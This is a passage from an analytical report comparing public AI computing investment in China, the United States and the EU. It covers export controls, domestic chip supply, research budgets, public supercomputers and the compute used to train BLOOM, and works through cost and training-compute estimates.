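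The cluster shows that customers will rent domestic chips if there are enough of them in one place and the software works. It is weaker evidence about other public centres, since Shenzhen has many AI companies and few cities could keep 14,000 chips busy. Builders could also build too much again. Tom's Hardware reports that the head of the chipmaker SMIC warned that companies had rushed to add capacity without fully thinking through how to use it. But CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, says in China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) that officials now care more about whether companies can find and use computing than about building it.

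### What export controls changed

From October 2022, Chinese buyers could no longer legally buy the best American AI chips. The US Commerce Department restricted chips that could transfer data to other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of speed. The score was the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 (312 × 16) and transferred data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

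Nvidia responded by selling China chips with slower connections to other chips. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was a similar version of the H100. Chinese companies that bought these chips lost fairly little performance. In October 2023 the department began restricting chips based on calculating speed, regardless of connection speed, which ended sales of both models to China.

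The next chip for China, the H20, was much weaker for training. Its peak 16-bit speed is 148 teraflop/s, about 15% of the H100's 989. Even at half the H100's price, it would give a buyer only about 30% as much peak speed for the same money. But its memory is fast, which matters more for running models than for training them, so the H20 suited China's market for running models, which was growing anyway.

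President Donald Trump's administration has since changed the rules repeatedly. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. It promised licences in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, to approved Chinese customers, with the government receiving 25% of the proceeds. Under the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule, officials decide on each licence separately, and sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States.

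The American decision to allow H200 sales to China was a major loosening of export controls, because the H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20. But Chinese customs officials reportedly blocked H200s in January 2026, before China's government approved some orders from large internet companies. It is unclear how many H200s, if any, have reached public computing centres.

### Domestic chips and the 80% rule

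The Chinese government's own plans would limit Nvidia's sales to those centres. According to Capacity's *China plans $295bn state-directed AI buildout* (2026), the 2 trillion yuan plan for state-run data centres would rely on Chinese suppliers such as Huawei for at least 80% of technology such as AI chips. Officials were still drafting the reported plan in June 2026. It doesn't cover private companies, so if both policies last, those companies will be more likely to buy H200s, and public centres will mostly get Chinese chips.

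Chinese makers shipped more than 820,000 AI chips in 2024, according to market figures cited by CAICT. That was about 30% of the Chinese market, up from 15% in 2023. These figures count all chips equally, regardless of performance, so Chinese makers' share of computing power may have been lower.

Manufacturing limits China's further progress in AI chips. The 2022 US export rules also restricted sales of advanced chip-making tools to China and kept foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC from freely making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI chip, to the restrictions. SMIC, which makes Ascend chips for Huawei, has to use older equipment, which makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce.

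In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Later evidence suggests a larger supply. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's data centre near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. The site uses Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. Huawei says that 384 of its 910Cs have a peak of about 300 petaflop/s, or 0.78 each, so the site would need about 100,000 of them, and more if many of its chips are the slower 910B. Huawei may have used chips from earlier years, including some that TSMC made, but an output of 200,000 a year would have left few for anyone else.

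Domestic computing is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the Horinger site at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 for the equivalent of one H100. At that price, the whole $295 billion state plan would buy about 3.7 million petaflop/s. China Daily reports that the industry ministry's target for 2030 is 9.8 million petaflop/s, 7.6 million more than in June 2026. The state plan would therefore pay for about half the increase, and companies would have to pay for the rest unless chips became much cheaper.

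### Which machines suit large training runs

A large training run needs thousands of similar chips with fast connections between them, and an owner willing to give most of them to one customer for months. Most local centres do not meet these requirements, whatever their combined capacity. The table shows how much computation some of the named machines could perform in 90 days at 30% utilisation if each worked on a single model.

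| Machine | 16-bit peak (petaflop/s) | Compute in 90 days, in GPT-3s |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan public centre | 400 | 3 |
| Longgang, first phase | 2,000 | 15 |
| China Mobile, Harbin | 6,930 | 51 |
| Beijing AI Public Computing Platform | 10,000 | 74 |
| LineShine, Shenzhen | 11,000 | 82 |
| Ascend 910C cluster, Shenzhen | 11,000–14,000 | 82–104 |
| Zhengzhou national node | 15,000–47,000 | 110–350 |

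The 910C cluster is given a range because its speed is uncertain. Its announced total of 14,000 petaflop/s implies 1 petaflop/s per chip, but Huawei's own figure of 0.78 petaflop/s per chip would give a total of about 11,000. The figures for local centres assume that speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, though the centres' owners do not always specify the precision.

Zhengzhou, in central China, probably has the largest of these public machines. According to Liu, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi said in July 2026 that 60,000 Chinese-made AI chips were running there, at the core node of a national network of supercomputers. Jiang did not name the chips, so the lower figure in the table assumes they are as fast as the Ascend 910s in Cloud Brain II, and the higher figure assumes they are 910Cs. Both figures assume that all 60,000 can work on one model, which is far from certain because the site serves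 users across the country.

There is better evidence for the Shenzhen 910C cluster. Huawei groups its chips into "supernodes", in which many chips share a very fast connection, so less data has to cross the slower network between groups. DIGITIMES reported that in a test with a 718-billion-parameter version of Huawei's PanGu model, training speed reached 93% of what perfect scaling would give as chips were added. This figure measures only scaling, so each chip could still have been running far below its peak. Nearly 50 tenants are also sharing the second phase, so perhaps none of them can get the whole machine for three months.

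Beijing's public platform passed 10,000 petaflop/s in a single cluster in March 2025. Its operators want it to support training and running trillion-parameter models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025).

The telecom operators have already trained their own large models. CAICT reports that China Mobile used a cluster of about ten thousand Chinese-made chips to train Jiutian, a model with 200 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. If all its parameters are active, the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 57 times GPT-3's training compute. A machine as fast as the one in Harbin would need about 100 days for this training run at 30% utilisation. Training took less compute if Jiutian is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

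LineShine has roughly the same 16-bit peak as the 910C cluster, but it has no separate AI chips. The National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen built it with a custom Chinese processor, and *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes the design in detail. Each of its more than 22,000 nodes has two general-purpose processors with built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic. On the 64-bit LINPACK test, LineShine reached 2,198 petaflop/s, compared with 1,809 for El Capitan, an American supercomputer.

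LineShine can train neural networks, and some of its users do. Dongarra describes a climate model that uses AI, a search through 10 trillion possible drug compounds and the training of billion-parameter models of how atoms interact. Several of these scientific programs need 64-bit precision, which language models don't. LineShine is inefficient for 16-bit work alone, drawing about 42 megawatts for the equivalent of 11,000 H100s. That is 3.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with about 2.1 at the Horinger site. LineShine could be used for a three-month language-model run, but this would displace the research it suits best.

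The server maker Sugon presented a larger cluster, the Dawning 8000, at a Shanghai exhibition in July 2026. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes it as China's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 chips. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular task) is a more realistic use for the older local centres. One in Hangzhou has served more than 500 local companies and universities and helped produce over 30 industry models, according to CAICT, without training any large model from scratch.

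## The United States: research budgets, proposals and public supercomputers

Chinese cities built AI computing centres to rent out, while the American government spent its AI money mainly on research grants. The government did already own the world's leading AI supercomputer. For fiscal 2020 (October 2019 to September 2020), it planned to spend nearly $1 billion on non-defence AI research. A widely quoted estimate put planned defence spending at another $4 billion, but the Pentagon's own figure was less than a quarter of that. Two later proposals would have provided far more money, but Congress funded only a small part of it.

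### Requests, authorisations and appropriations

American budget figures are easy to misread because they come from different stages of one process. Each year the president sends Congress a request, which is only a proposal. Congress may also pass an authorisation, a law that sets up a programme and names the sums it may later receive. Agencies can award grants and sign contracts only after Congress passes an appropriation, which provides the money, and they often pay it out over several years.

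The "nearly $1 billion" was the president's request for fiscal 2020, which came to $973.5 million according to the *Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019) from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. Congress provided more. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* shows that the following year's request of $1.5 billion was 34.4% above the amount enacted for fiscal 2020, so the enacted amount must have been about $1.12 billion. These totals are agencies' own estimates of how much of their research money goes to AI.

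Only $64.7 million of the request, or 7%, was in the category for large computers and their software. Half of the request was for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and a fifth was for the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Federal supercomputers are mostly funded from separate budgets. In the same year, the government requested about $1.3 billion for large-scale computing of every kind, including defence, so a count of federal "AI spending" excludes most of the money for federal supercomputers.

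The $4 billion for defence came from a keyword search. Cornillie, in *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, searched the Pentagon's research request for five terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network". The search found 346 budget activities, and $4 billion was their full combined value, even though AI was only a small part of some of them. Adding "autonomy" and "autonomous" raised the total to $7.9 billion. The original five terms had found only $1.4 billion a year earlier, and Cornillie suspected that part of the increase was "AI-washing". More than 70 of the activities had no recognisable AI component in the previous year's request.

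The trade publication Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon itself requested $927 million for AI and machine learning. Definitions of AI differ, and the Pentagon's may have been too narrow, but its figure is a better guide to planned AI spending than the full value of every project that mentions AI. Acharya and Arnold judged Chinese public spending on AI research in 2018 to be of the same order of magnitude as planned American spending for fiscal 2020, citing the $4 billion figure for defence. With the Pentagon's figure, the American total falls from about $5 billion to $1.9 billion, just below their estimate of $2.0–8.4 billion for China.

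### The National AI Initiative Act

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of a defence law that took effect on 1 January 2021. The text in the U.S. Code (2020) authorises $868 million for the NSF in fiscal 2021, rising to $1.055 billion in fiscal 2025, and $200 million for the Energy Department, rising to $262 million. These authorisations total $5.9 billion over five years. The act also authorises smaller sums for other agencies.

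The Act changed less than this total suggests. Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, noted that Congress was already close to meeting the Act's spending goals. The fiscal 2021 appropriation allowed the NSF to spend up to the authorised $868 million on AI, an amount the agency had requested anyway and twice what it had spent two years before.

NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026) estimates the NSF's AI research in fiscal 2025, the last year of the Act, at $890 million, about 16% below the authorised amount. The Energy Department's was $560 million, more than twice what the Act had authorised for its AI programme. Spending can therefore differ widely from the amount authorised, although the department's figure probably includes research outside that programme.

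### The commission's $32 billion

Two months after the Act took effect, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, asked for far more funding. In *Accelerating AI Innovation*, it called on the government to double funding for non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. That would have brought AI close to biomedical research, for which the NIH had a budget of $41 billion in 2020. The commission feared that companies were setting the direction of AI research and drawing scientists out of universities. It also wanted a new agency, the National Technology Foundation, to turn research into usable technology.

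Halving the $32 billion for each earlier year gives the path the commission had in mind:

| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Non-defence AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimate) |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (request) |

The figure for 2023 comes from an NITRD web page and includes a few defence offices. The others come from the 2026 supplement and exclude the Defense Department and its research agency, DARPA. Spending was not far below the commission's target in 2023, but it then stayed almost flat while the target doubled each year. By 2025 it was about a fifth of what the commission had wanted. The final figure for 2026 should be higher than the request, because Congress gave all five agencies examined in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development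 (R&D) Funding* more than the president had asked for. Even several times the request would be far below the $32 billion target.

Some of the reported growth in non-defence AI research funding since 2020, from $1.1 billion to $3.3 billion, may come from a change in what the NIH counts. The 2025 figure includes $976 million of NIH money for projects in which AI is only part of the work, a category in which the agency had listed nothing in the fiscal 2020 request.

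Peterson reports that the commission wanted defence spending on AI research to grow from about $1.5 billion a year to $8 billion by 2025. NITRD's tables list about $0.85 billion for the Defense Department and DARPA in fiscal 2025, though they may omit much of the military's AI spending.

*Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the shortfall is harmful because companies underinvest in early-stage research and in subjects such as AI security. This is a reasonable argument for more research money, but it has little to do with training compute, since CSIS expects industry to train the largest models. Large computers and their software made up about 7% of non-defence AI research funding in 2025, the same share as in the fiscal 2020 request. At that share, $32 billion a year would have included only about $2.2 billion for them.

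### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Initiative Act also set up the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force to plan a shared computing service for researchers who lack the machines that large companies have. In January 2023 the task force published *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, its plan for the resource, which would offer computing, data and training.

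The task force estimated that the service would need $2.6 billion from Congress over six years. This consists of $750 million every two years to keep the resources up to date and $55–65 million a year for operations, according to FedScoop, a news site about government technology. Most of the money would go to agencies that contribute resources, according to Federal News Network, and the service could start within 21 months of receiving funds.

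At $35,000 per chip, one $750 million instalment would buy about 21,000 chips of the H100 class. That price comes from an estimate by Pilz and colleagues that Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and $7 billion of hardware. In 90 days at 30% utilisation, the 21,000 chips could do about 160 times the computation used to train GPT-3. But the plan was to serve many researchers at once, and part of the money would have gone on data and software, so no single project could have expected that much.

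Congress did not appropriate the $2.6 billion. Instead, the NSF opened a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and private companies, using mostly existing machines and donated services. Nvidia pledged $30 million worth of computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Researchers and teachers apply for time on government and university supercomputers, credits for commercial clouds, and access to models and datasets. These allocations are much better suited to experiments, teaching and adapting existing models than to training a leading model from scratch.

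In 2025 the NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre for the service and offered up to $35 million over five years, a little over 1% of the task force's estimate. The money pays for staff and coordination rather than a new supercomputer. It is unclear how much computing the pilot gave out in 2026.

### The CHIPS Act

The government did find tens of billions of dollars for chip factories. The commission had suggested "perhaps $35 billion" to revive American chip manufacturing, and Congress had already authorised support in early 2021 through the CHIPS for America Act, but Peterson reported at the time that its backers still had to secure the money. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factories, and created a 25% tax credit for companies that built them.

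Like China's Big Fund, the law pays for factories rather than for computers to train models. A chipmaker has to build and equip the plant and learn to make chips there with few defects. Another company then packages the chips with fast memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its Arizona plant in 2021, expecting American support, and began volume production around the end of 2024. Nvidia presented the plant's first wafer of Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, more than three years after the Act, and the wafer still needed packaging in Taiwan.

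The factories therefore cannot have contributed much to training compute before 2026. The subsidies do not determine who gets the chips, but they may eventually make the supply larger or more secure, which would be a considerable benefit if a war or blockade cut off Taiwan.

The same law authorised large increases in science budgets, but Congress did not appropriate matching sums. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, says federal spending on AI research levelled out at around $3.3 billion a year despite the law.

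### Summit and the run nobody made

The government had enough computing power to train a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Summit, the Energy Department's machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the leading AI supercomputer in 2019. Its 27,648 V100s have a combined 16-bit peak of about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, it would do about 1.04 × 10^18 useful FLOP per second. GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP would then take about 300,000 seconds, or three and a half days. At the roughly 20% that OpenAI achieved, it would take a little over five days. (A footnote by Pilz and colleagues gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This must be a misprint, because they put Colossus at 2.0 × 10^20 and call it more than 50 times as fast as Summit.)

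The run would also have been cheap. Summit cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, so five days of its five-year working life would have cost roughly $600,000 in hardware, plus electricity at 13 megawatts. Renting the same number of V100-hours would have cost about $5 million.

Timing is part of the explanation. Summit opened in 2018, two years before Kaplan and colleagues showed how predictably language models improve with compute. Until then, there was little reason to use a whole supercomputer to train a language model. There was a reason after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but no laboratory is known to have trained a comparable model on Summit, which stayed in service until late 2024.

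Pilz and colleagues describe Summit as a machine for many kinds of scientific work. Research teams competed for time on it, mainly through the INCITE programme, whose reviewers judged the scientific value of each proposal. A general-purpose language model fitted this process less well than projects on materials, climate or fusion. Computing time was less of a problem, since training GPT-3 would have taken about 1.5% of Summit's yearly capacity, or a tenth of its chips for about eight weeks. Summit limited each job to 24 hours, but a training program can save its state and continue in the next job.

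Training a model of GPT-3's size on Summit would also have been technically difficult. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes for a model that large, so a single copy would have filled at least 175 of Summit's 16-gigabyte V100s. Splitting a model across that many chips takes specialised software and experienced engineers, as the PanGu-α team found, and companies were competing hard for such people. The commission reported that 57% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2019. Oak Ridge had skilled programmers and probably could have assembled a team if the project had been made a priority, but neither Congress nor the Energy Department had asked it to compete with OpenAI.

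### New machines and the Genesis Mission

After Summit, public machines improved more slowly than private ones. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading public AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, compared with 2.7-fold for companies' machines. The largest known public one in March 2025, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had a speed of about 44,000 petaflop/s, 22% of that of Colossus and near the top of the range estimated for China's Zhengzhou site. El Capitan could in principle match GPT-3's training compute in under seven hours at 30% utilisation, but it is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons.

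In October 2025 the Energy Department announced much larger AI machines, with companies paying part of the cost. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle are to help build two of them, Equinox and Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Equinox is to have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000. The partners gave their combined speed as 2,200 exaflop/s, or 2.2 million petaflop/s. That is 20 petaflop/s per chip, eight times the usable 16-bit peak of 2.5 petaflop/s for Nvidia's GB200, so the figure must refer to arithmetic with far fewer bits and probably assumes sparsity as well. At 16-bit precision, Solstice would have about 250,000 petaflop/s, nearly six times El Capitan's speed and a quarter more than Colossus had in March 2025.

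At Oak Ridge, the chipmaker AMD and the server maker HPE are partners in two more machines. Lux was due in early 2026 and Discovery is due in 2028. AMD put the combined public and private investment at about $1 billion. The department hosts the machines, the companies supply equipment and capital, and both sides share the computing time. It is unclear how much of the new capacity at the two laboratories was working by late 2026.

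President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, a month after these announcements. The order requires the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and commercial AI services in one platform. Researchers are to use the platform to train scientific models and build AI agents that help plan and run experiments. The department had 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific problem.

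An executive order can't appropriate money, so the Genesis Mission depends on what Congress provides and what companies contribute. Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million in July 2025 for work on scientific data and AI models, and in December the department announced more than $320 million in investments for the mission. The department's regular budget leaves little room for more. The president's fiscal 2026 request, made six months before the mission was launched, would have cut the department's AI research from $560 million to about $449 million, according to NITRD.

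The same request included $745 million for all the department's large-scale computing outside its nuclear weapons agency. At Colossus's price per chip, the hardware for Solstice alone would cost $3.5 billion, nearly five years of that budget. That estimate is likely low, because Solstice uses Blackwell chips, which cost more than the H100s in Colossus. The department can probably get a machine of that size only if companies pay for most of it, and they will expect a large share of its computing time in return.

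## The European Union and France: shared supercomputers and the BLOOM model

In 2018 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), set a target of €20 billion a year for investment in AI. The Commission promised only about €1 billion a year itself and expected member states and companies to supply the rest. As in the United States, much of the public computing power was in scientific supercomputers that many researchers share. One project used 384 chips on a French supercomputer for nearly four months to train BLOOM, a language model that took nearly a quarter more training compute than GPT-3. The project received the computing time through a grant worth about €3 million.

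### The target of €20 billion a year

The Commission's 2018 plan aimed for combined public and private investment of €20 billion in total over 2018–2020, then €20 billion a year over the following decade. The Commission kept the yearly target in its 2021 plan, although investment elsewhere had since grown quickly. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), the Commission had no documented analysis to justify these targets. It also never specified how much governments should contribute or how to measure progress.

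The EU easily passed the first target. The Commission's research centre estimated AI investment at about €8 billion in 2018, €12.5 billion in 2019 and €16 billion in 2020, or nearly €37 billion in all. An earlier outside study had estimated only €2.4–3.2 billion for 2016. The two studies probably counted different things; otherwise, investment roughly tripled in two years. The auditors thought the targets lacked ambition and noted that the gap between American and European investment had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020.

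If EU investment had kept growing at the 2020 rate, it would have passed the €20 billion target in 2021. The Commission had no comparable data for 2022 or 2023 to confirm whether investment then stayed above the target.

The Commission aimed to spend €1.5 billion of its own money on AI research and innovation in 2018–2020 and signed grants worth €1.4 billion, including €0.2 billion for recipients outside the EU. For 2021–2027 it promised €7 billion, or 5% of the €20 billion a year. In 2021–2022 it signed €1.4 billion of grants, short of its €2 billion target, mainly because the EU adopted its new research programme late. The auditors estimated these grant totals by searching project titles for terms such as "machine learning", because the Commission had not labelled its AI projects consistently. This method misses AI projects with less obvious titles.

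Little of this research money bought large computers. Digital Europe, the EU programme for digital infrastructure, has separate budgets of €2.2 billion for supercomputing and €2.1 billion for AI. The AI budget pays for resources such as shared collections of data and sites where firms can test AI products. The 2018 plan envisaged €1.5 billion for the test sites, but by the time of the audit the Commission had committed €110.8 million, about 7%.

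The EU also tried to attract private capital, much as Chinese guidance funds do. The Commission and the European Investment Fund each put up €50 million to guarantee investments in AI and blockchain companies, and expected total investment of about €1.3 billion over ten years. The scheme had paid out €394 million by the end of 2022. When the auditors examined 20 of the companies, they found that 60% had not demonstrated any breakthrough in AI and that around half were based outside the EU.

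### French and German pledges

Among national governments, France and Germany announced the most public money for AI. France promised €1.5 billion for 2018–2022 and later added €1.5 billion for 2022–2025. Germany set aside €3 billion for 2019–2025 and raised this to €5 billion in 2020. Spread evenly, the first French pledge comes to €300 million a year and the full German one to about €700 million, together matching the Commission's €1 billion. The Commission and the two governments would have supplied about a tenth of the €20 billion, and most of the rest would have had to come from companies.

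France seems to have kept most of its promise. In February 2025, *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), from the government's Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, put investment in AI research and technology since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion, over four-fifths of the combined pledges. That figure may include money the state had committed but not yet paid. The national audit office, the Cour des comptes, seems to have taken a favourable view overall, since the subtitle of its *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) calls for consolidating the successes of French AI policy and widening its scope.

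It is less clear how much of Germany's €5 billion reached projects. National spending is also hard to relate to the EU target. Only nine of the 20 national authorities that answered a European Court of Auditors survey had set multi-year targets for public AI spending.

### EuroHPC and its machines

The EU and more than 30 European countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which they set up in 2018. For the three machines in the table, the EU agreed to pay about half the cost and the host country, sometimes with partners, the rest. Each side receives computing time in proportion to its contribution. EuroHPC gives out the EU's share through open calls in which reviewers compare proposals, while the national partners allot theirs under their own rules.

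The costs below include several years of operation. As in the earlier table of Chinese machines, the last column assumes that the whole machine trains one model at 30% utilisation.

| Machine | Opened | Cost | AI chips | 16-bit peak (petaflop/s) | Compute in 90 days, in GPT-3s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI, Finland | 2022 | About €200 million | About 12,000 AMD MI250X | 4,600 | 34 |
| Leonardo, Italy | 2022 | About €240 million | About 13,800 Nvidia A100 | 4,300 | 32 |
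| JUPITER, Germany | 2025 | About €500 million | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 23,700 | 176 |

LUMI or Leonardo could in principle match GPT-3's training compute in under three days, but no user can expect a whole machine for long. Climate scientists, physicists and drug researchers from all the paying countries compete for time on it. Sharing makes sense for scientific infrastructure, but it means the last column greatly overstates what any one AI team could do.

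JUPITER has roughly half the 16-bit peak performance of the American machine El Capitan. It ranked fifth in the TOP500 list of November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). LISA, an extension of Leonardo, entered the list for the first time, and Alice Recoque, a second European machine of JUPITER's class, is due in 2027.

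### How France's computing grant produced BLOOM

The best-documented large training run on a European public machine took place outside EuroHPC, on the French national supercomputer Jean Zay. GENCI, the agency that buys France's research supercomputers, owns the machine, and a computing centre of CNRS, the national research organisation, operates it. In 2021 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, organised BigScience, a year-long project in which about a thousand researchers set out to build a large language model that anyone could download. GENCI and CNRS gave the project computing time worth about €3 million. The official description of the model, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), lists the French government, Hugging Face and the contributors' own organisations as funders.

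The grant was time on a machine that France was already running, so it avoided most of the losses that occur between a pledge and usable compute. The project didn't have to find outside investors, and it couldn't spend the grant on salaries or buildings. There is also no wait for chips to be delivered after a grant of this kind is announced.

*BLOOM* (2022) reports that the team trained the model on 48 servers with eight Nvidia A100s each, 384 chips in all, and kept four more servers in reserve in case of failures. Each copy of the model took up 48 chips, so eight copies could train at the same time on different text. Training took about 3.5 months and used 1,082,990 chip-hours. If all 384 chips ran throughout, that many chip-hours would take slightly longer, about 117 days.

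BLOOM has 176.2 billion parameters, almost the same as GPT-3, and the team trained it on 366 billion tokens. The usual rule gives:

6 × 176.2 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Running at the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 teraflop/s for all the recorded hours, the chips would have done:

1,082,990 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 1.22 × 10^24 FLOP

Utilisation was therefore about 32%, well above the 20% or so that OpenAI reached for GPT-3 on older chips. The BLOOM team reported a top speed of 156 teraflop/s per chip, half the chip's peak, but this includes recalculating discarded results, which PanGu-α's training also involved. Without the repeated work, the top speed was about 117 teraflop/s, or 37.5% of the peak. Interruptions and slower periods probably explain most of the difference between 37.5% and 32%.

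The 384 chips that trained BLOOM had a combined peak speed about a ninth that of Cloud Brain II, the Chinese machine that trained PanGu-α. Yet if the lower estimate for PanGu-α is right, BLOOM took more than seven times as much training compute. One reason is that BigScience kept its chips for the whole run, whereas Peng Cheng Laboratory withdrew half the chips training PanGu-α midway. Software probably helped too, since the BigScience team adapted Megatron-LM, Nvidia's program for splitting a large model across many chips, while the Chinese team was working with both new chips and new software.

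The grant's €3 million value also looks reasonable. It works out to €2.77 per chip-hour of the final run, and the true rate was lower because the grant also covered trial runs. Buying the same 52 servers would have cost more, about $8.5 million with networking, including $4.2 million for the 416 A100s at $10,000 each.

BLOOM came out in July 2022, two years after GPT-3, but did not clearly outperform it. On HELM, a broad set of English-language tests from Stanford University, BLOOM scored about the same as the original GPT-3 and below newer models such as Meta's OPT, which is about the same size. However, only about 30% of BLOOM's training text was in English. The rest covered 45 other languages and 13 programming languages, so an English test misses much of what the compute was for.

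The team had also made the model too large for the amount of text it was trained on, as OpenAI had with GPT-3. BLOOM's 2.1 tokens per parameter were only slightly more than GPT-3's and about a tenth of those for DeepMind's Chinchilla. DeepMind published the Chinchilla results in March 2022, the month BLOOM's training started, too late to change the plan. By then the largest companies had moved well beyond GPT-3's scale. Google's PaLM, announced that April, used more than six times as much compute as BLOOM.

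*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) describes a new section of Jean Zay with 1,456 Nvidia H100s, which France installed in 2024. The section offers researchers up to 12.75 million chip-hours a year. The chips together reach about 1,440 petaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the stated peak of 125.9 petaflop/s can't be for that precision. At BLOOM's utilisation, the section could repeat BLOOM's training run in about ten days.

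The Lucie run was much smaller. Training the model, which has about 7 billion parameters, took 574,564 chip-hours over roughly three months, around 5% of the section's yearly capacity. By the usual rule, training on the study's figure of about 2.3 trillion tokens would take roughly 10^23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's training compute. At peak speed, the chips could have done that much computation in only about 5% of the reported hours. Either the run was inefficient or the chip-hour total includes more than the final training.

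### AI factories

From 2024, the EU tried to make its shared machines more useful to companies through AI factories, each of which combines a supercomputer suited to AI with training, data and technical help for start-ups and researchers. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Factories calls* (2024) estimated the EU's contribution to new or upgraded AI supercomputers at €400 million for that year, out of a total budget of up to €800 million.

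The first seven AI factories are in Spain, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg, Sweden, Germany and Greece. EUbusiness reports an investment of €1.5 billion, half of it from the EU. That averages about €210 million per site, close to the full cost of LUMI. But some of the money pays for services, so the total doesn't imply seven more machines of LUMI's size at current prices.

### InvestAI and the gigafactories

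In February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a much larger plan to mobilise €200 billion. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the EU was to add €50 billion. Most of the total was therefore private money, as with China's "new infrastructure", although here the Commission itself announced the figure. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each.

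EuroHPC invited bids for the gigafactories on 30 July 2026. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) described this as a €30 billion call for up to seven sites, with only about €1 billion committed. According to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026), an opinion piece from a European digital-policy think tank, the EU and member states won't pay for construction but will promise to buy computing time once a site is running. Private partners have to finance the site until then.

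The EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating states must at least match them. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget. Another €4 billion depends on its post-2027 budget, which it has yet to adopt.

At the maximum support rate of 17%, the full €5 billion would support about €29 billion of equipment, close to the advertised €30 billion. The €1 billion already committed would support only about €6 billion. The Commission expects each site to need at least €4–5 billion, so at that rate the committed money would support little more than one gigafactory.

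The organisers nevertheless plan to spread the money over several sites. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, the first of the call's two lots is for up to four projects, with up to €100 million from the EU for each. Even if member states match that sum, the total is at most 5% of the cost of a €4 billion site. Such a purchase might reassure a bank, but the operator would still need other customers for nearly all of its capacity, at least until the later money arrives.

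On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids for the AI gigafactories and had moved the deadline to 3 December. Having no bids three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since large consortia often submit at the last moment. Two weeks later, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for the first lot again, to 4 February 2027, this time because member states needed to complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. Eighteen states had signed the agreement to buy computing time together, but evidently not all had secured the money. No gigafactory contract appears to have been signed by early December 2026.

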